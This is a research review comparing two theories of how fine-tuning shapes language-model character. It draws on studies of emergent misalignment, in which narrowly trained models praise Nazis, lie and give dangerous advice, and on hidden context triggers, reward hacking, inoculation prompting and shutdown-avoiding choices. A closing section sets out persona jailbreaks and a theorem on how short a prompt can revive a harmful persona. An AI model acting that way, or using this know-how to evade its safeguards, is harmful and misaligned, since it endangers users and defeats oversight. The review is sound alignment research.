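In the trait-space picture, modest amounts of training shift the model's position in proportion to the number of examples, and undoing the shift takes about as much good data as the bad data that caused it. This picture has no second character for training to strengthen, so how rare such a character was beforehand doesn't matter.

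The side effects of fine-tuning depend on the angles between trait directions. Suppose *u* and *v* are trait directions of length one. If fine-tuning pushes the activations a distance *s* along *u*, the trait with direction *v* changes by *s*(*u · v*), which is *s* times the cosine of the angle between them. If recklessness and malice have a cosine of 0.8, a push of 10 units towards recklessness also adds 8 units of malice. If the two directions were at right angles, it would add none. Fine-tuning on narrow bad data should therefore change some other traits more than others, and which ones change most should depend on the data.

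### Emergent misalignment

The main test case is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning to the user. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that on subjects unrelated to code, the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original rates as 20% of answers to eight selected questions, but only 6% of answers to 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. When the researchers reworded prompts to resemble coding tasks, the rate on the eight questions rose from 20% to 65%.

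Betley and colleagues ran two controls, and neither produced broad misalignment. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but had the user ask for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class. The gradient formula explains the second result. If the user asks for insecure code, the Assistant and a malicious character would both write it, so the answer does not change the posterior and the push is zero.

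Later work suggests that presenting insecure code as educational does not always prevent misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the control with GPT-4.1 and again found almost no misalignment on the ordinary questions. But when they framed the questions as material for a class, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. In Nadaf's experiments with Qwen2.5-14B, models trained on "educational" code gave misaligned answers 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% for models trained on plain insecure code.

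Harmless data can have a similar effect. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in this field, trained models on unusual aesthetic tastes and on scatological tastes. About 5.9% and 4.5% of their coherent answers, respectively, were misaligned, which is comparable to some results with openly malicious data. Liking bad art might suggest a contrarian or a troll, but it is little evidence of malice. The mixture picture can fit this result only if it allows for many kinds of unpleasant character.

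The picture better predicts the effect of stronger evidence. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of training on two kinds of answers to similar everyday questions, those that were merely incorrect and those written by a model told to be evil. In two models, the evil answers caused much more misalignment and barely changed scores on a general knowledge test, whereas the incorrect answers caused almost no misalignment but lowered the scores. A malicious character is far more likely than the Assistant to write an evil answer, so the formula predicts a large shift toward that character. But openly evil data is also less narrow, and a model moving along a scale of malice would respond to it too. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) adds that harmful examples differ in how much misalignment they cause, and that the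 worst examples for one model are not the worst for another.

### One kind of answer or two?

If emergent misalignment mixes two characters, individual answers might fall into two groups, one clearly harmful and one clearly fine. The published scores can't show whether they do. Nadaf's judge model rated alignment from 0 to 100 but used only about ten different values, so peaks in the scores may come from how the judge model assigns numbers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites work in which the rate of misalignment changed substantially when researchers applied different judges or thresholds to the same answers.

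Nadaf's averages count against a clean split. In a model fine-tuned on bad advice, 27.7% of answers were misaligned, meaning they scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. If all the others had scored about 92 for alignment, as answers did when an intervention prevented the misalignment, the average would have been at least 67 instead of 34. Incoherent answers could explain part of the gap, but the average coherence was 86, so many answers must have had intermediate alignment scores. However, a harmful mode might produce mildly bad answers as well as terrible ones.

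The share of misaligned answers also varied widely by question, from zero on some to nearly half on others. These experiments used a fresh conversation for each question, so they cannot show whether harmful answers occur together in the same runs.

### The "toxic persona" and the way back

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) looked for the change inside GPT-4o. The researchers split the model's activations into 2.1 million features, selected the 1,000 whose activation rose most after harmful fine-tuning, and steered the model with each. The feature with the strongest effect activates on quotations from morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that ask the model to adopt a persona. Adding this "toxic persona" feature made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

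Wang and colleagues explain this in much the same way as the mixture picture. They say the model learns bad characters in pre-training, and fine-tuning amplifies them because they make the bad answers more probable. When they rewarded reasoning models for bad answers, the models sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their working notes. The reward was only one number per answer, which suggests that training drew on something the model already had.

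But other features besides the toxic persona were involved. Some of the ten most effective responded to sarcasm, satire or understatement, and different datasets strengthened different combinations. Models trained on insecure code produced more text about control and violating privacy, while those trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice. No model's pattern of misbehaviour matched that of a single feature. The trait-space picture predicts this variety, whereas the mixture picture can explain it only with several harmful modes. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering with single features raised misalignment to as much as 62% in aligned models and brought it close to its original rate in misaligned ones.

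Wang and colleagues quickly reversed the misalignment they had caused by training a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. After 35 steps of training on secure code, with four examples per step, only 0.1% of the model's answers were misaligned. The same number of steps on correct health advice, which has nothing to do with code, reduced the figure to 0.5%. Some other kinds of misbehaviour did not fully return to normal within 180 steps. *Emergent Misalignment & Realignment*, a separate report on small open models trained on dangerous medical advice, also found that further training could restore their original alignment.

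About 140 good examples undid 6,000 bad ones, which seems to favour the mixture picture. However, most of the bad examples may have been unnecessary, since misalignment rose early in *An Emergent Mirage*. The rapid realignment in that study also came largely from an accident of the data, because the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, most of the apparent speed disappeared. Wang and colleagues succeeded with two unrelated datasets, which makes it less likely that a single accident of this kind explains their result, but does not rule it out.

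### What remains after good training

Dubiński and colleagues trained misaligned GPT-4o models on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. Misaligned answers to ordinary questions almost vanished. But when a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, as in the insecure-code data, 0.41% of answers were still misaligned, compared with none from the original model. A standard test can therefore miss the small amount of misalignment that remains.

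Mixing good and bad data from the start produced a much larger effect. GPT-4o models trained on ordinary conversation mixed with up to 90% insecure code gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time. With the Python prompt, the rate was 22.3% for the mix with 20% insecure code and 25.0% for the mix with 90%.

Neither picture, in its simplest form, explains why the harm almost vanished from ordinary conversation. If the harmful mode had one weight for all contexts, training would change that weight until it equalled the mode's average posterior probability over the training examples. With nine clearly harmful examples to every good one, the weight would move towards 0.9. If the model instead had one position in trait space, the same data should have moved it a long way.

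The result makes sense if the weights depend on the context *x*, as they do in the full mixture formula. Training on good conversations then lowers the harmful mode's weight in conversation, while training on insecure code raises it in coding contexts. A trait-space model can also explain the result if its position depends on the context. Dubiński and colleagues use the term "conditional personas". In another experiment, they trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were poisonous, and every poisonous recipe was for a fish dish. The model answered harmlessly when asked about boredom on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the question was about a fishing trip. Similar triggers remained after inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction to the training data to excuse the bad behaviour.

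### Does misalignment arrive suddenly?

A sudden change partway through training would be consistent with a rare mode that grows slowly at first and then faster. In 2025, Turner and colleagues reported such a change in models fine-tuned with a minimal set of add-on weights. According to the summary in *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), the models learned their directions for misalignment within a narrow window of training steps. The same summary describes a study by Arnold and Lörch in which behaviour changed well after the size of the gradients peaked.

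*An Emergent Mirage* tried to reproduce the transition in Qwen2.5-14B. The add-on weights turned sharply at around step 200 of the first round of training, but the turn did not coincide with the rise in misaligned answers, and no similar spike appeared in later rounds. Nadaf's results are also evidence against a slow start. He measured how the first training step changed the model's preference for misaligned answers on each question. These changes predicted the later ones about as well at step 20 as at step 375. But most of the predicted movement was common to insecure and educational code, so it may be weak evidence about a harmful mode in particular.

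The amount of harm can also change smoothly. Before any harmful training, Nadaf had the model read the same answers attributed to a reckless speaker and to a cautious one, and extracted a group of directions from it. He then added these directions to the original model at five increasing strengths, and the rate of misaligned answers rose from 0.0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%. As in the steering experiments of Bigelow and colleagues, this curve is consistent with both discrete and continuous structure.

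### Do different datasets lead to the same place?

If one harmful mode were responsible, different kinds of bad data should all move the model in the same direction. Soligo and colleagues reported this convergence in 2025 among models trained on different datasets. They computed a direction for each model from the difference between misaligned and aligned answers. Most of the cosine similarities between these directions were above 0.8, and removing one model's direction from another reduced the second model's misalignment. Nadaf likewise found a shared direction in three models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice, with a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random add-on weights.

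*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026) extended this to attention heads, the components that move information between words. Haseeb and Tahir trained Qwen2.5-3B on the same three kinds of advice and ranked the heads by how strongly each moved the model towards misalignment. Three heads were in the top five for all three datasets. Restoring each model's top five heads to their original state reduced misaligned answers from 50.7% to 12.5% for financial advice, 41.7% to 11.1% for sports, and 38.9% to 22.9% for medicine. These rates come from only nine questions, but restoring each selected set reduced misalignment more than restoring any of ten random sets.

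All these datasets contain bad advice in a question-and-answer format, and this shared format affects how similar their directions are. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared a wider range of data. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had a cosine similarity of −0.04. In Qwen2.5-32B, rewriting the medical advice as code with the same content reduced its cosine similarity with the original to 0.46. In the Olmo model trained on medical advice, removing the model's own direction lowered misalignment from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3%.

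Similar results across advice datasets don't show that there is a single harmful persona. The trait-space rule for side effects describes the full set of results more naturally, because it holds that training pushes the model in similar directions only when the data are similar. A mixture of characters could still produce these results if advice and code data make different bad characters more likely, or make the same one more likely in different contexts.

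Li and colleagues also tested whether emergent misalignment is a general switch to an evil persona. Using the model's activations before any harmful training, they measured how far each of 822 user prompts was from the average training prompt. The fine-tuned models tended to answer more harmfully when a prompt was closer to that average, with a mean rank correlation of −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and dataset. When the researchers told four models that had not had the harmful training to be evil, the mean correlation was only −0.08. They conclude that emergent misalignment is not a universal change of persona.

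The correlation for the evil prompt varied widely around that average, from −0.66 in Olmo to +0.69 in Gemma. In Olmo, prompting and fine-tuning gave nearly the same pattern. A mixture with context-dependent weights also predicts more harm near the training data, because fine-tuning raises the weight of the harmful mode most in contexts similar to that data, while an instruction to be evil raises it everywhere. The study is therefore good evidence against a uniform switch, but not against modes in general.

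### Why broad misalignment is easier to learn

A model trained on insecure code could learn to write insecure code and change in no other way. Soligo and colleagues argued in a second paper (2026) that this narrow solution is harder to learn than broad misalignment, and that the two have separate directions in the activations. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for training schedules that would fit the narrow data at least as well while keeping the model better aligned elsewhere, but found no strong run that did both.

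Both pictures can explain why the effect spreads beyond code. In a mixture, raising the weight of an existing bad character helps the model fit all the training answers at once, while a narrow solution requires it to also learn when not to use that character. In a trait space, the model can move along an existing direction that affects many answers, and confining the effect to code would take a more complicated change. Both explanations also fit the mixing experiments, where good conversation gave the model a reason to learn when not to behave badly, which data consisting entirely of insecure code does not provide.

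### Damage to the characters themselves

Both pictures assume that training only changes which character the model expresses and leaves it able to express others. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that harmful fine-tuning also damages this ability. They had models from four families play 100 characters, such as a Himalayan tour guide, and answer 30 questions about morality on a scale from 0 to 5, ten times each.

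After training on insecure code, GPT-4o chose either end of the scale in 73% of its answers, up from 19% before. Training on secure code, which contained nothing harmful, also raised the figure to 48%, an increase more than half as large. The contrast between the two was clearer on a personality questionnaire, where the figure was 30% before training, 60% after insecure code and 27% after secure code.

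The characters also became less consistent. Costa and Vicente measured consistency as the inverse of the average spread between repeated answers, and it fell by an average of 75% after training on insecure code and 60% after training on secure code. For GPT-4o, the ten answers to the same question by the same character differed by at least four points in 109 of 3,000 cases after insecure code, 2 after secure code and none before. Differences that large, which look like a model alternating between two responses, occurred in under 4% of cases even after insecure code.

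General knowledge did not measurably decline. In Qwen3-235B, the activations for 1,000 characters varied along fewer directions after training on insecure code, but the effect was small in most layers. In the last layer, the effective number of directions fell 10.5% from the original model, about 7 percentage points more than after training on secure code. This comparison is based on one training run for each kind of data.

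Shifting every character towards malice would not produce that loss of variety. Playing toxic characters also did not reproduce the moral profile of the insecure models, because the toxic characters scored low on care and fairness while most of the insecure models still scored high. The damage could occur alongside a change of weights or position, and it would make recovery harder. Good training could make the Assistant common again without repairing the distinctions between the other characters. Repeating the questionnaires on a realigned model would show whether those distinctions had been repaired.

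### Which picture fits which finding

The educational control favours the mixture picture, although less strongly than it first appeared to. Fast reversal also favours it, if the effect still appears with better-matched data. The varied side effects of different datasets favour the trait-space picture. The findings that matter most for durability fit either picture, provided that character depends on context.

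| Finding | Mixture picture | Trait-space picture |
|---|---|---|
| A legitimate reason for insecure code reduces the spread of harm | Predicted | Possible, if the reason changes the direction of the push |
| A few good examples reverse the change | Predicted while the Assistant keeps some weight | Expected only if few bad examples caused the change |
| Different data cause different kinds of harm | Needs several harmful modes | Predicted |
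| Similar data converge on one direction | Predicted | Predicted |
| Harm is strongest near the training data | Needs weights that vary with context | Needs a position that varies with context |
| Larger doses of a direction cause more harm | Predicted | Predicted |
| Played characters become extreme and inconsistent | Not explained by weights alone | Not explained by a simple shift |

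## How should the Assistant be trained under each picture?

If training selects among characters, developers should choose each training answer by asking what kind of character would give it. If training instead moves a single character along continuous scales, developers should measure its traits and keep training until each one reaches the level they want. The two approaches often lead to the same training data, but they imply different risks.

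### What an answer implies, and how far to push

Suppose a company wants its chatbot to keep its system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation) secret. It could train the model to claim not to know the instructions, or to say that it can't reveal them. *The persona selection model* predicts that training on the first reply, which is a lie, would make the Assistant more willing to lie elsewhere, because the lie is evidence that the speaker is dishonest.

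On the trait-space picture, the lie also does harm by making the model less honest, but developers could offset it with other data that makes the model more honest. This is risky because the two effects do not always cancel out. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on a mixture of good conversation and insecure code, and the models behaved well in conversation but badly in contexts related to code.

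Moving one trait without disturbing others also takes more training than it might seem. Suppose the directions for warmth and flattery have a cosine of 0.8, and a developer wants 10 more units of warmth and no more flattery. If *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the pushes along the two directions, they must satisfy

*s*₁ + 0.8*s*₂ = 10 and 0.8*s*₁ + *s*₂ = 0.

The solution is to push 27.8 units towards warmth and 22.2 units away from flattery. If the cosine between the two directions were 0.95, the push towards warmth would have to be 103 units. Any trait that the developer hasn't measured may also shift.

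### Inoculation prompting

Training data often contain behaviour that a developer doesn't want and can't easily remove. Inoculation prompting leaves the bad answers in place and changes the prompts instead:

1. Find the unwanted behaviour in the data, such as code that passes the one visible test and fails on everything else.
2. Write a short instruction that requests this behaviour.
3. Add the instruction to the training prompts, leave the answers as they are, and fine-tune the model.
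4. Leave the instruction out when the model is in use.

Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play. The child learns to act, but would learn to bully if praised for real bullying.

Two groups developed the technique independently and published it in October 2025. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths problems whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. Without an added instruction, the model learned to answer unrelated questions in Spanish and in capitals too. When every training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model almost never used Spanish but still often used capitals. An instruction about capitals had the reverse effect.

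The same group found that one instruction, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets. One contained insecure code, one reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), and one only odd tastes in art and music. The models still learned the narrow habit in each dataset. A similar instruction that left out the bad behaviour gave no protection.

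Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, trained Qwen-2-7B on programming solutions that all cheated by hard-coding the expected result. With two of the four inoculation instructions they tried, the model still solved more problems correctly than before training. They think it learned correct syntax and how to follow instructions from the cheating solutions. But the method can be sensitive to wording. In a test of sycophancy (here, agreeing with a user's wrong answer), telling the model to "behave" as if the user's solution was right worked much better than telling it to "respond" that way. Inoculation also made two of six models more likely to misbehave when a user asked them to.

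### Does a trait-space account explain it equally well?

Under the mixture picture, inoculation against cheating works for the same reason as the educational control with insecure code, because a bad answer is weak evidence of a bad character when the prompt requests it. If the harmful mode has a weight of 0.01 and the request lowers the likelihood ratio from 1,000 to 1.5, the push on that mode (its posterior minus its weight) falls from 0.90 to 0.005.

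The "malicious, evil assistant" instruction may work differently, by raising the harmful mode's weight in that context before training begins, since it doesn't make insecure code innocent. At a weight of 0.99, an answer 1,000 times more likely under the harmful mode produces a push of only 0.01. An inoculation prompt can therefore work either by making the answer innocent or by evoking a character who would give it.

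The trait-space account is simpler. Suppose the training answers call for a trait level of 10 and the model starts at 0. Without an instruction, training must supply all 10 units. If the instruction alone moves the model to 8, training must supply only 2, and the model ends up at 2 once the instruction is removed. Tan and colleagues give a similar explanation, in which the instruction makes the answers less surprising and so reduces the pressure to change the model in general. Preventative steering applies the same idea by adding a trait direction to the activations during training.

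Both accounts predict that the instructions that best bring out a behaviour before training will also best prevent the model from learning it when used during training. Wichers and colleagues tested this and found that the two effects correlated at 0.57 for cheating on code in one model, 0.57 for sycophancy, 0.69 for toxic replies and 0.90 for relying on a misleading cue in restaurant reviews. One result fits neither account well, because a worked example of cheating brought out no cheating before training but still worked well at preventing the model from learning to cheat.

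The experiment with Spanish and capitals fits the trait-space account slightly better. Every training answer combined the two habits, yet the inoculated model wrote capitalised English, which appeared in none of those answers. Two separately adjustable scales would produce this directly, while a mixture needs a mode for each combination. But language and typography are hardly character traits, so the result is weak evidence about whether honesty and kindness can also vary independently.

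Later tests exposed a weakness in inoculation that neither account covers. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on facts that match Hitler's biography, using the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". All the test questions had the same unusual format as the Hitler examples. Without a system prompt, most of the inoculated models never or almost never called themselves Hitler, compared with 31% of the time for models without inoculation. With the inoculation prompt, the inoculated models did so close to 100% of the time. Many of them also did so when the prompt was "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

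An instruction with the opposite meaning should lower the weight of an unexpected character under the discrete picture, or move the model away from it along a scale under the continuous one. The models had apparently learned to associate the persona with the prompt's wording as well as its meaning. A second inoculation prompt, about well-known people of the 20th century, worked much better, and only prompts very close to it brought the persona back.

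Training on a model's own answers reduces the problem, and the mixture formula explains why. If the model writes the answers itself, the average posterior of each mode equals its weight:

Σ_y *p*(*y* | *x*) · *r*ₖ(*y*) = Σ_y *w*ₖ · *p*ₖ(*y* | *x*) = *w*ₖ.

Training a model on its own unfiltered answers changes almost nothing, because the pushes from different answers cancel on average. Dubiński and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write false answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt, then trained it on those answers. To keep the pushes from cancelling, they discarded every answer containing a word that began with "a". They also discarded refusals and correct answers, which left some push towards lying. Afterwards, harmless and opposite prompts no longer triggered misalignment. The exact inoculation prompt still triggered it in 11.6% of answers, compared with 21.6% when another model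 had written the training answers.

### Better AI characters in the pre-training data

Inoculation changes what an example implies about the Assistant, but developers can also change which characters a model knows before post-training begins. Marks and colleagues worry that once a model learns the Assistant is an AI, it will draw on the AIs in its pre-training text, including HAL 9000 and the Terminator. Some desirable traits, such as comfort with being switched off, are also rare in fiction. They therefore suggest adding stories about AIs that behave admirably.

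In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They generated millions of documents, including news articles, stories and lectures, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. These made up about 1% of the training text. Each test question offered a choice between an aligned action and a misaligned one that would help the AI gain power, avoid shutdown or pursue other goals. They wrote documents to match only one of the two sets of questions. The table gives the rate of misaligned choices before post-training.

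| Pre-training text | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about aligned AIs | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples helped more than removing bad ones, even on questions that no added document covered. Much of this effect remained after the models received the same post-training. With a system prompt calling for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on extra aligned documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. That gap of 25 percentage points was down from 36 before post-training, but the comparison is inexact because the prompt also changed.

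In the main comparison, the model trained on extra documents about misaligned AIs ended up better aligned than the ordinary one, although Marks and colleagues cite the study as evidence that such documents make the finished Assistant worse. Bayes' rule would predict the opposite result, since higher starting odds of a harmful mode lead to higher final odds after the same evidence. If post-training moved both models equally along a scale, the one that started worse would also end up worse. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target, but they found lasting harm in some models that received the bad documents only late in training.

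These results come from small models answering two-option questions, and each version was trained only once. Tice and colleagues also found that documents about good AIs did not prevent emergent misalignment. A better starting character therefore may not resist later training.

### Synthetic Persona Pretraining

The documents in that study describe how AIs behave. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) instead added short first-person comments in the desired character's voice to about 10% of the pre-training documents. Another model wrote the comments using a constitution, a written set of values and rules. Half of the annotated text was harmful and half harmless, so that the character would not appear only next to harmful material. A special marker introduced each comment, and the same marker later introduced the Assistant's replies.

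They compared five versions of a model with 3 billion parameters, each pre-trained on 500 billion tokens and post-trained in the same way:

- ordinary pre-training;
- pre-training that learned nothing from harmful documents;
- comments throughout pre-training;
- comments only in the final stage of pre-training, called midtraining;
- comments throughout, repeated in midtraining.

The models that saw comments from the start followed the constitution best. They ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while the others ranked learning and creativity highest. On moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted, comments from the start reduced risky choices by about 18 percentage points compared with ordinary pre-training, and by about 19 compared with comments in midtraining only. In a smaller model trained on a fifth as much text, the reductions were only about 2 and 4 points.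 Comments in midtraining alone protected against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) at least as well as comments from the start.

Tice and colleagues found less benefit from starting early than Minder and colleagues did. After post-training, their model that saw aligned documents throughout training made misaligned choices 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for one that saw a tenth as many documents at the very end. The studies' results may differ because many of Tice and colleagues' documents described situations close to their test questions, whereas Minder and colleagues tested whether values carried over to unfamiliar dilemmas.

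Minder and colleagues also varied the share of safety examples in post-training from 0% to 60%. A small share sharply improved resistance to jailbreaks, and the gains levelled off at about 5%. Constitution following and choices in the dilemmas hardly changed. Developers who hold the trait-space picture would expect this if refusing harmful requests and weighing values are separate scales, and the safety examples move only the first. Under the mixture picture, training on a safety example does little to favor the new character over the old one if both would give the same response, even if it teaches the model when to refuse.

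The clearest evidence for selection comes from an experiment with missing post-training examples. For each of five articles of the constitution, the researchers removed every example that cited the article and trained the model on the rest. The model whose pre-training included comments from the start still cited the missing articles, on average at 21% of its usual rate. The model with ordinary pre-training never cited them, because it had never encountered them. Post-training had apparently connected the Assistant to a character with habits that the post-training data did not show. A shift along a few broad scales would not easily produce a specific article number.

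This connection, which Minder and colleagues call persona binding, depends on post-training answers that match the character. When they used the original answers from public datasets instead, most of the advantage on the dilemmas disappeared. In the smaller model, third-person comments and plain summaries improved constitution following very little over ordinary pre-training, so the benefit seems to depend on a recognisable speaker as well as on information about good values.

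Further training on chemistry text then weakened both kinds of alignment. The success rate of one set of direct harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model. The models with comments from the start still did better on values but were not clearly better at resisting these requests. The rule that training reweights characters does not predict this loss of alignment, because chemistry text is little evidence of a malicious speaker. General forgetting explains it better, especially since the models also lost the ability to answer with a single letter. Mixing 3,000 of the original safety examples into the 60,000 chemistry examples restored both kinds of alignment.

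Minder and colleagues conclude that post-training selects the Assistant's persona but cannot install values the model did not learn in pre-training. The evidence does not establish the second claim, because they post-trained small models on 300,000 single-turn conversations, without the reinforcement learning that large developers use. Longer or different post-training might have installed the values.

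### Old directions in a finished model

If pre-training builds the scales and post-training only moves the Assistant along them, trait directions should survive from one stage to the next. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* tested this for evil, sycophancy, rudeness and humour in OLMo-3-7B. Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pre-training. The earliest had a cosine of about 0.3 with their final versions. Two random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so the early and late directions are clearly related. Even the early directions could strengthen their traits in the finished chatbot.

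The traits developed at different rates. The direction for evil reached its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, while the direction for humour was still weak at the end of pre-training. This suggests that a model acquires at least some components of character separately, and whole characters may be combinations of them.

The researchers then applied the early directions after each stage of post-training. Their effect fell most after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. If character lies on a trait scale, this training could have moved the Assistant further from evil, so the same push no longer brought it as close. If character is a mixture, the training could have made an evil mode so rare that the same increase in log-odds had little visible effect. The directions persisted through post-training, which supports movement along an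 old scale. This is also compatible with selection, because a character selected in post-training could be built from old traits. To show selection, the study would have had to follow whole characters and find several traits rising and falling together.

One exception was a second model, Apertus-8B, in which directions for evil taken from before 13 trillion tokens of training had almost no effect on the finished chatbot. Developers who want to measure traits before post-training would need to check that each direction still works afterwards.

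### Does a firmer Assistant play other characters less well?

Developers want the Assistant to keep its character under pressure, but users also want it to write villains and play a tutor or a child. On the mixture picture, training that concentrates weight on one character could make the others harder to elicit.

Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *PerMix-RLVR*, studied a related cost of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer and rewards correct ones. In their simplified model of this training, each style of answering has a weight, and the training multiplies the weight by

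1 + (*e*^(1/*β*) − 1) · *μ*,

where *μ* is the chance that the style leads to a correct answer and *β* sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. Suppose *e*^(1/*β*) is 100, and a mathematician's style is right 90% of the time while a small child's is right 10% of the time. The factors are then 90.1 and 10.9, so the mathematician's style gains about eightfold on the child's. The reward never mentions style, but it makes the childlike style rarer.

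The experiments only partly match this prediction. Oh and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on school maths problems, rewarding correct answers, and found that its score for staying in character on a separate role-play test fell slightly, from 3.19 to 3.06. Ordinary fine-tuning on written solutions to the same problems lowered the score further, to 2.53, so the loss isn't specific to rewards for correct answers. When the researchers kept the same rewards but added a randomly chosen persona to each training prompt, the score rose to 3.41. On a harder set of maths problems, the model's accuracy under the least helpful persona also rose from 28.6% to 41.0%, compared with 34.0% after the standard reward training.

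Robustness in this study means that a model's maths stays accurate whatever persona it is given, not that its Assistant resists being replaced. Sturgeon and colleagues came closer to measuring that resistance when they challenged the false beliefs of their character-trained Llama, but they were testing how firmly it held one character. Costa and Vicente found that even training on secure code made a model's other characters less consistent, so narrow training may reduce a model's range of characters whether or not the data are harmful. Testing a model on their 100 characters before and after character training would show whether making the Assistant firmer also makes the other characters less consistent.

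## Does a leftover harmful persona make jailbreaks unavoidable?

Post-training can make a harmful persona extremely rare without removing it. Users can't change a finished chatbot's parameters, but they choose the text it reads, which makes jailbreaks possible. Some jailbreaks give the model a new identity, and others show it many examples of an assistant breaking the rules. Others approach a forbidden subject gradually over several turns, or contain strings of characters that are meaningless to humans. *Blind Compliance* (2026) describes persona-based jailbreaks as particularly effective.

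A theorem from 2023 implies that if a harmful persona keeps any weight, a fairly short prompt can bring it back. The theorem relies on a strong assumption about how that persona behaves, and the trait-space picture has no equivalent.

### The theorem

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave every sentence a score between −1 (very bad) and +1 (very good) for some behaviour, such as politeness. They wrote the model's distribution over texts as a mixture of a badly behaved component *P*₋ and a well-behaved one *P*₊:

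*P* = *w* · *P*₋ + (1 − *w*) · *P*₊.

If the two components differ enough and the bad one stays bad, there is a prompt of about

(1/*β*) · (log 1/*w* + log 1/*ε* + log 4)

sentences after which the whole model behaves almost as badly as *P*₋ alone.

- *w* is the weight of the harmful component before the model has read anything.
- *β* (beta) measures how easy the components are to tell apart. When *P*₋ writes a text, each new sentence raises the log-odds of *P*₋ against *P*₊ by more than *β* on average.
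- *ε* (epsilon) is the remaining gap. If the harmful component's average score is never above −0.8, an *ε* of 0.1 means that the prompted model's average score falls below −0.7.
- log is the natural logarithm, and log 4 is a constant from the proof.

The proof has three steps. First, imagine sampling *n* sentences from *P*₋. On average they provide more than *βn* units of evidence for *P*₋, so at least one such text *s* provides that much, which makes *P*₊(*s*)/*P*₋(*s*) smaller than *e*^(−*βn*). Second, Wolf and colleagues show that after reading *s*, the average scores of the model and of *P*₋ differ by at most

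2 · (1 − *w*)/*w* · *P*₊(*s*)/*P*₋(*s*).

The third step is to choose *n* large enough that the last ratio is below *wε*/4. The difference is then less than *ε*/2, which is within the permitted gap. Solving for *n* gives the formula.

Suppose the harmful component has a weight of one in a billion (*w* = 10⁻⁹), *β* is 10 and *ε* is 0.1. The three logarithms are 20.7, 2.3 and 1.4, which add up to 24.4. Dividing by 10 gives 2.4, so three sentences are enough. A *β* of 10 is a lot of evidence, since it makes a typical sentence about 22,000 times more likely under the harmful component. The table shows how the number of sentences needed changes with *w* and *β* when *ε* is 0.1.

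| Starting weight *w* | Evidence per sentence *β* | Formula | Whole sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 10 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10 | 2.4 | 3 |
| 10⁻¹⁸ | 10 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1 | 24.4 | 25 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.1 | 244.1 | 245 |

Making the persona another billion times rarer adds only two sentences. Reducing the evidence per sentence helps far more.

Common safeguards increase the length of the prompt needed for a jailbreak but don't make one impossible. Generating *n* answers and showing only the best one adds a log *n* term to the formula, so choosing from a thousand answers raises the required length in the worked case only from three sentences to four. A protective system prompt increases the required length in proportion to its own length. In a conversation, the Assistant's refusals also count as evidence for the Assistant, which the user has to outweigh.

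The theorem guarantees that a suitable prompt exists, but the proof constructs that prompt by sampling from the harmful component, which an ordinary user can't do. The theorem also covers only the next sentence the model writes, while a dangerous answer may need many.

### What the theorem assumes

Wolf and colleagues note that any language model can be written as a mixture, for example by the sources of its training text, and that the parts can then be sorted into a worse group and a better one. This split can be made without discovering anything about the model's character. The theorem's conclusion depends on the further requirement that the worse part remain harmful under every prompt.

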